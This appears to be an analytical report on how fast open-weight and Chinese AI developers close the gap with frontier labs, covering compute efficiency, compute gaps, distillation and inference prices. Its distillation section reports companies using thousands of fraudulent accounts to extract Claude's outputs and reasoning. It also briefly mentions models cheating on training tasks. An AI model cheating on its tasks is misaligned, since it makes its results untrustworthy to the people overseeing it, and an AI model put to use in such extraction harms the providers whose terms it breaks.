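The oldest examples of catch-up are measured in dollars, so they reflect cheaper chips as well as better methods. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photos, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a fall of at least 3.8-fold a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, Mosaic said it had matched GPT-3 for a tenth of the cost, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

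### A formula for the catch-up time

Suppose a leader trains a model with *C* operations and a follower can afford only *C*/*R*. Each year the requirement falls by a factor *g*, and the follower's training compute grows by a factor *h*. After *t* years, matching the leader's model takes *C*/*gᵗ* operations, and the follower can afford (*C*/*R*) × *hᵗ*. The follower catches up when these are equal, which happens when (*g* × *h*)*ᵗ* = *R*. Taking logarithms gives:

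*t* = ln *R* / (ln *g* + ln *h*)

For a tenfold gap and a constant budget, *R* is 10 and *h* is 1, so *t* is 2.30/ln *g* years. The follower needs 25 months to catch up if the requirement falls threefold a year, 15 months if it falls sixfold, and 9 months if it falls twentyfold. A hundredfold gap takes only twice as long to close as a tenfold one, because each year's progress divides the remaining gap by the same factor.

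A fixed dollar budget buys more computation each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the improvement in operations per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year, which shortens the catch-up time from 15 months to 13. If the follower also spends more, so that its training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it catches up in 10 months.

The formula assumes that both developers start with equally good methods. If the leader's private methods get twice as much out of each operation, the effective compute gap is 20-fold instead of tenfold, which adds 4.6 months when training requirements fall sixfold a year. The formula also gives the time between the two training runs, while measured lags run from one release or demonstration to another. Measured lags are therefore shorter than the formula's answer if the leader holds its model back longer than the follower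 does.

### How fast the requirement falls

For years the standard estimate was that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance fell about threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The paper fitted an equation that uses a model's size, training data and date to estimate how well it predicts text. The compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, accounted for about a fifth of the gains over nine years. The 2024 study covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models appeared.

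Experiments suggest that no single number can describe this progress. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, with varying amounts of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of text prediction, but 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Improvements to the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, saved about the same proportion of compute at every scale. The value of *g* therefore depends on the level the follower is trying to reach, and an estimate from small models may be too low for large ones.

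In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effects of better data and better methods separately. They trained small models on every combination of the public recipes and public text collections of 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations each. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better models cut it 3.7-fold. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they cut compute about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Followers could use all of these gains because the recipes and data were public. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of better designs was to make very large training runs possible.

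*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a newer estimate that covers capability more broadly, using the scoring method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. As Scher describes it, the main calculation treats a model's capability as *k* × log(training compute) + *b*, where *k* is the value of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods. Models in the same family share most of their methods, so comparing small and large ones gives *k*. The researchers then calculated *b* for every other model and measured how fast it rose. The result was about sixfold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026).

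That figure is sensitive to *k*, which is estimated from 12 models across three generations of Meta's Llama. Suppose better methods raise scores by 5 points in a year. If a tenfold increase in compute also adds 5 points, those methods are equivalent to 10 times as much compute. If it adds 10 points, they are equivalent to only 3.2 times as much.

Scher instead measured catch-up directly. For each of 13 levels on Artificial Analysis' index, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through their compute over time. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year for the median level and 57-fold a year in a weighted average of the levels, which is the source of the "60×" in the title. Two of Alibaba's models fit the trend. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with roughly a tenth of the training compute,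 a reduction of about fortyfold a year.

The results for single levels are much less reassuring, ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The method selects the model that used the least compute at each level, so one underestimate of compute can set the trend, as can a first model that used far more compute than it needed. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with so much less compute, by Scher's data, that a week's progress in training can't explain the difference.

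Rohin Shah, who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, argued in the comments that the result was driven by Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which both used very large amounts of compute. Scher removed them, and the average fell only to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold, so Shah withdrew that objection. He also objected that later models have had more practice on similar tests, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute for each answer. These objections are harder to answer. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Shah agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up, and his forecast for one DeepSeek model implied about 13-fold.

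The table converts these estimates into the time needed to close a tenfold gap on a constant budget.

| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Yearly factor | Months to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models built with the recipes and data of 2019 to 2025 | 1.9 | 44 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction by 231 models | 2.7 | 28 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main estimate | General capability, adjusted for compute | 6 | 15 |
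| Ho and colleagues (2025), appendix | Least compute needed for each level | 10 (median) | 12 |
| Scher, median level | Least compute needed for each level | 16 | 10 |
| Scher, weighted average | Least compute needed for each level | 57 | 7 |

The estimates rise down the table mainly because they include more of what helps a follower. The first two cover pretraining only. The main 2025 estimate leaves out models known to be distilled, which makes sense for a study of the frontier, but followers can use distillation too. In the appendix to the same paper, nearly the same approach as Scher's gave results from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the researchers considered it unreliable. For catch-up, a rate between 6 and 20 seems the most reasonable assumption.

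Agreement among the lower figures is weaker evidence than it looks. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 2024 estimate with a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a finding of about threefold by Gundlach and colleagues. The threefold figure is for the price of using open-weight models, which can fall at a different rate from the cost of training them.

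### How large the compute gap is

Many leading open-weight models come from China, where US export controls limit access to the best chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate that the four buildings that seemed to house AI chips had a power capacity of 286 megawatts. They then used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips were probably inside.

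The buildings already operating at Horinger held about 113,000 Huawei chips. The main type of chip has about three-quarters of the performance of an Nvidia H100, a common unit of comparison, so the site was equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

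Other comparisons give gaps of a similar size. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. If any of these ratios were the gap between two training runs, and the follower's budget stayed constant, the catch-up times in months would be:

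| Comparison | Gap | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, capacity since 2022 | 7.2 | 22 | 13 | 8 |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 | 29 | 18 | 11 |
| Nvidia and Huawei, production | 25 | 35 | 22 | 13 |

Nearly all of these are longer than the lags researchers have observed. However, the ratios probably overstate the gap that matters, because Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and this capacity isn't included in the figures for Huawei's production or for chips on Chinese soil. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times Horinger's, and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

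The formula compares single training runs, which are smaller than many people assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates were typically too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many of the runs had used far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

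Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3.2-Exp, an unusually efficient open-weight model from September 2025. A Claude model trained with 10²⁶ operations would have used about 26 times as many, but one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ would have used only about 8 times as many.

Horinger could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. That assumes 81,000 H100s, each able to perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, of which developers typically get perhaps 40% in training. Even at the low end of Cottier and Bye's interval, the run would take less than three months. The site probably serves many customers, so no single developer is likely to have all of it. But a shortage of chips would not by itself prevent a Chinese company from training a model on the scale of most of Anthropic's.

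The shortage is more likely to hurt a developer's ability to serve customers and test new ideas, which also require chips. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company that can run fewer experiments will find fewer improvements of its own. In the formula, this is a difference in methods, which widens the effective gap even when the final training runs are the same size.

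### Why followers are faster than the formula

The formula gives 15 months for a tenfold gap, sixfold progress and a constant budget. The lags in the LessWrong study were 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. Four changes to the assumptions could explain the difference.

- The gap may be smaller. At sixfold progress, a six-month lag implies that the leader used only 2.4 times as much training compute as the follower, and a ten-month lag implies 4.5 times as much.
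- Catch-up may be faster. A tenfold gap closes in ten months if the requirement falls 16-fold a year, which is Scher's median. Closing it in six months would take a hundredfold fall.
- Followers' budgets may be growing. If their training compute grows 2.6-fold a year, sixfold progress is enough for a ten-month lag. A six-month lag would require 17-fold growth, which no company could sustain for long.
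- Followers may train on the leader's outputs, which gives them some of the benefit of the leader's spending.

Budget growth comes on top of *g*, whatever value is used. Scher's estimate already includes the effect of training on a leader's outputs, because Scher included distilled models, so an analyst who uses that rate should not count the effect again.

The formula can account for the longer lags. Additions to the world's computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If followers' training compute has grown at the same rate, a tenfold gap and sixfold progress give a lag of 10 months, at the top of the range for private benchmarks. Several modest changes together bring the result close to the 4 to 6 months seen on public benchmarks. A fivefold gap, tenfold progress and training compute that doubles every year give 6.4 months. Some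 of the remaining difference may not be real, because public tests probably overstate how capable open-weight models are.

In protein structure prediction, Boltz-1 matched AlphaFold 3's headline accuracy six months later with about a quarter of the computing time. At that rate, the computing time required would fall about 16-fold in a year. But Boltz-1's developers had a published method and public data to work from, which developers trying to match a closed language model lack.

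### Why the leaders can stay ahead

Cheaper training does not necessarily bring followers closer to the frontier. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown attribute this to two effects of improved efficiency. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of capability, while the performance effect raises the level that every developer, including the biggest spender, can reach on a given budget.

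The equation from the Rosetta Stone paper shows how the two effects can balance. If capability is *k* × log(training compute) + *b*, better methods raise *b* for everyone. However high *b* rises, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute stays behind by the capability that a tenfold increase in compute adds.

That result depends on both developers' compute growing at the same rate. Pilz and colleagues note that investment has grown fastest among the largest spenders, which widens the gap. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI*. If a follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute and benefits only from falling chip prices, its compute grows 1.3-fold a year. If training requirements fall sixfold a year, the follower then matches the leader's current model 13 months after it was trained, but takes 20 months to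 catch up with the model the leader trains a year later. If the follower's compute also grew fourfold a year, the lag would stay just under 9 months. Open-weight models have stayed within a year of the frontier on most measures, so their developers' compute has probably grown faster than falling chip prices alone would allow.

The leaders may also keep improvements to themselves. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that OpenAI had published the design and training methods of GPT-2 but almost nothing about GPT-4. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Followers have to rediscover such methods, hire people who know them or wait for a leak. Secrecy also makes Kaplan's figures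 less reassuring for followers, because Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress. A follower with nearly as much compute as the leaders may be further behind in methods.

OpenAI's data suggest that leaders' methods improved quickly in 2026. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how poorly each one predicts unseen text, in this case the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Some of the fall could come from larger training runs, and the post does not show how much less compute the newer methods need.

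gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic explanation. On this account, OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. A single jump of this kind would lengthen the lag until followers had worked through the same improvements, while a lasting acceleration would keep lengthening it unless the methods spread.

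Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what followers have to match. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

Followers can catch up completely on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further investment has hardly mattered since. In the model of Pilz and colleagues, a ceiling weakens the performance effect but not the access effect, so smaller developers catch up with a leader that can no longer improve. The same can happen on an old benchmark as scores approach 100%, even while the leader keeps pulling ahead on harder work. It can also happen with a practical task that a model either completes or does not. Once a model is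 good enough for the task, a better one adds little, so a follower catches up when it can afford to reach that level.

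## Distillation and other post-training

Followers can also catch up through distillation, which means training on the leader's outputs. Controlled experiments show that distillation helps small models a lot, while large models can gain similar skills from reinforcement learning on their own attempts. How much of the short lag distillation explains is disputed. Followers have so far matched the skills of models they could not use about as quickly as those of models on sale. This suggests that distillation is not essential, but there are few such cases.

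### How distillation works

The developer first chooses prompts that cover the skill it wants, such as competition problems or bugs to fix. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers, if possible with the reasoning behind them. It then tests the answers, for example by running the code or checking the final number, and discards the bad ones. Finally, it trains its own model, the student, to predict the text it kept, token by token. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.

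In one small example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The example comes from *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

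Larger efforts use far more examples, usually around a million prompts, according to AI researcher Nathan Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that competitors also used its model Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that distillers may want it to write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

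Outsiders get less from distilling a closed model than its owner does. In the original form of distillation, the student learns the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, but an API does not reveal enough for that. Most closed models also hide their full reasoning. Lambert thinks answers without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from his newsletter Interconnects, he suspects Google stopped showing the reasoning of its Gemini models because it feared distillation. Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to get Claude to reconstruct its reasoning.

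Collecting enough answers is another obstacle. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and a single account can send only a limited number of requests. Distillers therefore spread their requests over many accounts, but thousands of similar prompts about one narrow skill form a pattern the seller can detect. The seller can then close the accounts or, as US security agencies recommend, subtly alter its answers to make them less useful for training. Lambert doubts that any company can block distillation completely while selling access to its model.

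Even a complete set of a teacher model's answers may not improve the student. Lambert writes that some teachers unexpectedly make the student worse, and that the best teacher is often a smaller model rather than the strongest one.

### What a student can learn

Early results were discouraging. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge and coding, models trained on general ChatGPT conversations did no better than before, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout, which misled the raters.

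Training on a narrow skill worked much better. On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before any distillation, 15% after training on general conversations, and 27% after training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test. ChatGPT scored 31%, so the narrow training closed almost two-thirds of the gap. The researchers concluded that developers of open models would gain most from building better base models, which are the models that pretraining produces.

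By January 2025, base models had improved and teachers could supply long worked solutions. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples generated with R1 to train its six smaller models. It also tested whether one of them, built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, could have learned as much without a teacher. For this comparison, DeepSeek gave the same base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems. *DeepSeek-R1* reports the results:

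| Benchmark | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH (500 problems) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, although it had no reinforcement learning. DeepSeek added that reinforcement learning on small models takes enormous computing power and may still not match distillation.

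Large models depend much less on a teacher model. R1-Zero, the 671-billion-parameter version trained only with reinforcement learning, scored 77.9% on the same AIME, higher than the distilled 32-billion-parameter model. The full R1, which was also trained on worked examples, scored only two percentage points higher than R1-Zero.

R1-Zero may still have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by those models, though it says it did not add such text on purpose. To check whether this mattered, it applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released before o1 and therefore before reasoning models' output had spread on the web. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. Reinforcement learning can therefore build some reasoning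 skill without a reasoning model to copy, although 22.3% is a low score.

Distillation transfers reasoning methods better than knowledge. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the AIME mathematics exam, three times the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it scored 33.8%, below GPT-4o's 49.9%.

Models that fit on a gaming card therefore have the most to gain from distillation. They can be distilled from open-weight models such as R1, which nobody can withdraw. Cutting off access to closed models would affect these small models mainly by delaying the large open-weight models they learn from.

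### The accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax redirected almost half its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic concluded that the companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models.

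Other American companies have made similar reports. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024, and Google found a growing number of attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. In April 2026, the White House accused China-based organizations of "industrial-scale" distillation. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

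The strongest official claim about distillation came in September 2026, in a joint advisory by three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. The advisory described distillation as the core of the development strategy of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, "not merely a supplement". Its summary says distillation makes development "significantly shorter" but does not estimate by how much.

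Some dates in the advisory are hard to reconcile with its claims. It lists a dozen American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of them, including Claude 3.7, came out after the original R1, and GPT-5 came out only in August 2025. DeepSeek could have used these for later versions of R1 and V3, but not for the original R1, which caught up with o1 in January 2025. The list does not include o1.

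The advisory also says that Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3, whose weights Moonshot released about seven weeks after Fable 5's launch. But MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a company can start collecting data from a new model within a day, so Fable 5 may have contributed to the last stages of K3's training, though it can't have contributed much to the earlier ones.

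When US officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to the Reuters report. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed and said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

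Distillation is common outside China too. The American company Thinking Machines used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot's open weights gave Thinking Machines a legal way to do this, whereas OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors.

### How many months distillation might save

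Lambert estimates that the exchanges Anthropic reported came to 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is 1% to 3% of the text on which DeepSeek pretrained V3, too little for distillation to replace pretraining. But it is 8 to 20 times the size of the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build, and he thinks it could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

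Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. That may be right for a whole model, but they could be enough to improve a single skill, since Gudibande and colleagues did that with only about 6,000 examples.

Lambert wrote in February that distillation was not a crucial factor in the Chinese companies' post-training, and that its effect on the lag would not be easy to measure. Estimates of how fast training requirements fall allow a rough guess. Under the main 2025 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which excludes models known to be distilled, a developer with a tenth of the compute would take 15 months to catch up. Under Scher's median estimate, which includes those models, it would take 10 months. The five-month difference is only a guess at distillation's effect, because the two estimates also differ in method.

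### The case for followers' own training

Another explanation for the short lag is that followers are good at reinforcement learning. Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so a teacher's answers are of little direct use. Beren says the hard parts, which developers have to solve themselves, are building varied tasks, preventing the model from cheating on them and checking the results reliably.

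A model needs to succeed occasionally before it can learn from its successes. Without a teacher model, developers can sample many answers from their own model, train it on the best ones and repeat, though this takes more computing power. They can also pay experts to write solutions, as American laboratories do. Beren believes that Chinese companies could hire such experts at home, and that they use American models mainly because doing so is far cheaper.

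Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of what post-training can add. Z.ai wrote in its announcement of 14 August 2026, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), that "scaling post-training is all we did" and that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, seven points more than GLM-5.2 scored two months earlier. That put it level with Kimi K3, which has almost four times as many parameters, and three points behind Claude Opus 5.

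Z.ai trained the model in many simulated workplaces. In one task, the model had to find out why a machine-learning program had become slow, speed it up, and prove that the results were still as good. Z.ai's staff could not build enough of these workplaces by hand, so AI agents built many of them. A separate agent checked whether each task was solvable and graded the attempts. Z.ai accepted a grader's verdict only if the grader passed a correct solution and failed an unfinished one.

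In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert considers the model evidence against the importance of distillation. He argues that nobody can simply distill training environments, the systems that run them or the methods for combining them.

However, even with a shared base model, GLM-5.3's improvement could still have come from distillation, which is itself a form of post-training. Z.ai did not disclose the data it used for GLM-5.3, and the US advisory alleges that the company had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. A teacher model can also write tasks and grade attempts for reinforcement learning, so a company that used reinforcement learning may still have relied on a teacher. GLM-5.3 shows that post-training can improve a model quickly, but not how much of the improvement came from Z.ai's own work.

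Lambert offers two further explanations for the short lag. Chinese companies may be buying some of the same training environments as American laboratories, from the same American suppliers. Chinese companies also release finished models sooner, which he thinks is probably the most important factor. He estimates that Z.ai takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If so, the Chinese companies are further behind technically than the gap between release dates would indicate.

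Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives a reason to doubt that followers catch up quickly because they have better ideas. It points out that many of the most notable advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of computing power, which also pay researchers more. This is weaker evidence against Lambert and Beren, whose argument requires only that followers can reproduce known methods well.

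### A test from withheld models

Other developers can't distill from a model that a laboratory demonstrates but does not sell. If distillation is essential, the skills of such models should take longer to spread than those of models on sale, counting from the demonstration in both cases.

The table pairs similar skills from models that were on sale and models that were not.

| Skill | First closed model | On sale at the time? | Open-weight match | Lag in months |
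|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% on AIME 2024 | o1-preview | yes | DeepSeek R1 | 4.3 |
| Gold medal score, IMO 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | no | DeepSeekMath-V2 | 4.3 |
| 35% on SWE-bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | GLM-4.5 | 2.2 |
| 60% on SWE-bench Pro | Claude Mythos Preview | selected partners only | GLM-5.2 | 2.2 |
| Jacobian counterexample | Claude Fable 5 | yes | none known | at least 4.6 |
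| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | OpenAI's AI system | no | none known | at least 6.5 |

Withholding access to the model made no visible difference in the first two pairs. In the third, no open-weight model is known to have matched either result, so the difficulty of research mathematics may matter more than access. The table does not support the view that distillation is essential.

Three pairs are too few to rule it out, though, and followers may have had a good substitute for the withheld model. Claude Opus 4.7 was released to the public within weeks of Mythos Preview's demonstration, and it also scored slightly higher than GLM-5.2 on SWE-bench Pro, at 64.3%. So Z.ai could have learned everything it needed from a publicly available model. Scores from 65% to 77% would be a better test, because at first only Mythos Preview had reached them.

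The same problem affects cyber skills. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 slightly outscored the restricted-access Claude Mythos 5 on one benchmark and scored far below it on another. GPT-5.6 Sol was close to Mythos 5 on both, so a follower with access to Sol would not have needed access to Mythos 5.

A fair test needs a skill that a withheld model has and that no model for sale comes close to having. The evidence would favor distillation if open-weight models repeatedly took several months longer to match such skills than to match those of models for sale, or if they began to catch up only once the withheld model went on sale. It would count against distillation if the two lags were about equal, or if open-weight models often matched such skills before the withheld model went on sale.

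The skills of withheld models may also be harder to match, which would lengthen the lag even if distillation played no part. If other closed laboratories matched a withheld model at their usual pace while open-weight developers took much longer than usual, lack of access to the model would be the more likely cause.

Both sides have made predictions that such a test could check. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, argued that abilities built on distillation may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that restricting models such as Mythos and Fable would cause only a temporary setback, and that independent companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek would suffer most, because laboratories inside large technology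 companies, such as Alibaba's, can train on data from those companies' other businesses. If restrictions slowed Moonshot much more than Alibaba, that would be evidence that distillation had been making up for a shortage of data.

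## What it costs to run a model at a given level of skill

The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Users' bills have not fallen nearly as fast, because newer models generate more tokens and people give them longer tasks. Models that fit on a gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier when Epoch AI last measured them, in August 2025. They are probably further behind on long agent tasks.

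### Price per token, per task and per success

Multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens per task gives the price of one attempt. Dividing that by the success rate gives the price per successful task:

price per success = (price per token × tokens per attempt) / success rate

A model that succeeds 30% of the time needs 3.3 attempts per success on average. The formula assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed and that the user can recognize a success. The table applies it to two invented models, counting only output tokens.

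| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $2 | $10 |
| Tokens per attempt | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| Price per attempt | $0.12 | $0.15 |
| Success rate | 30% | 90% |
| Price per success | $0.40 | $0.17 |

Model A's tokens cost a fifth as much as Model B's, but each success with Model A costs 2.4 times as much. If checking each attempt takes a dollar's worth of a person's time, the cost per success rises to $3.73 for Model A and $1.28 for Model B.

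Sellers charge for input as well as output. The forum post *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize* presents a price index of 1,752 products from 44 sellers, in which output tokens cost 3.74 times as much as input tokens on average. About one product in five had a caching discount, which cut the price of text the model had already processed by 66% on average.

Caching matters most for agents, which reread their earlier work at every step. The average attempt at a SWE-Marathon coding job uses 27 million tokens. Suppose that 26 million of them are text GLM-5.2 has already processed, 700,000 are new input and 300,000 are output. At the prices in *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* ($0.26, $1.40 and $4.40 per million, respectively), the attempt would cost about $9, or $39 without caching. GLM-5.2 solved 13% of those jobs, so each success would cost about $70 with caching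 and $298 without.

GLM-5.2 may still be better value. The same article cites an Artificial Analysis assessment that the model offers similar skills to Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost. At that ratio, each success on SWE-Marathon would cost half as much with GLM-5.2 as with Opus 4.8.

### How fast the price of a fixed score has fallen

In early 2025, Epoch AI found that the lowest price of a model that could match earlier milestones on six benchmarks had fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the milestone. For example, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's open-weight Phi 4 scored 53% at 12 cents per million. The 9-fold to 900-fold range is now mainly of historical interest. It excludes the extra tokens that reasoning models generate, and Epoch AI was unsure whether the fastest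 falls, all from the previous year, would last.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running a model on a benchmark by multiplying the total number of tokens it used by the lowest price per token available at the time. They then estimated how fast that cost fell at a constant score among the models that gave the best value. Between April 2024 and November 2025, it fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on a set of AIME-style mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold a year, but it came from only 13 data points, and its 90% interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

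The newest broad estimate is somewhat higher. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the price falls 13-fold a year across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The price falls fastest when a skill is new, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. If "cheap" means a tenfold lower price, the lag at those rates is six to seven months at first and about 18 months once the skill is two years old.

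In the paper's main example, the price fell much faster than average. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 per question with an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025. (The paper calls it o3, but the date fits the smaller o3-mini.) Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 per question, 725 times less. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold. Both models are closed, so OpenAI still controlled access to the cheaper one.

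CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of skill fell about 30-fold in the year to August 2026, using Artificial Analysis's measured cost per task.

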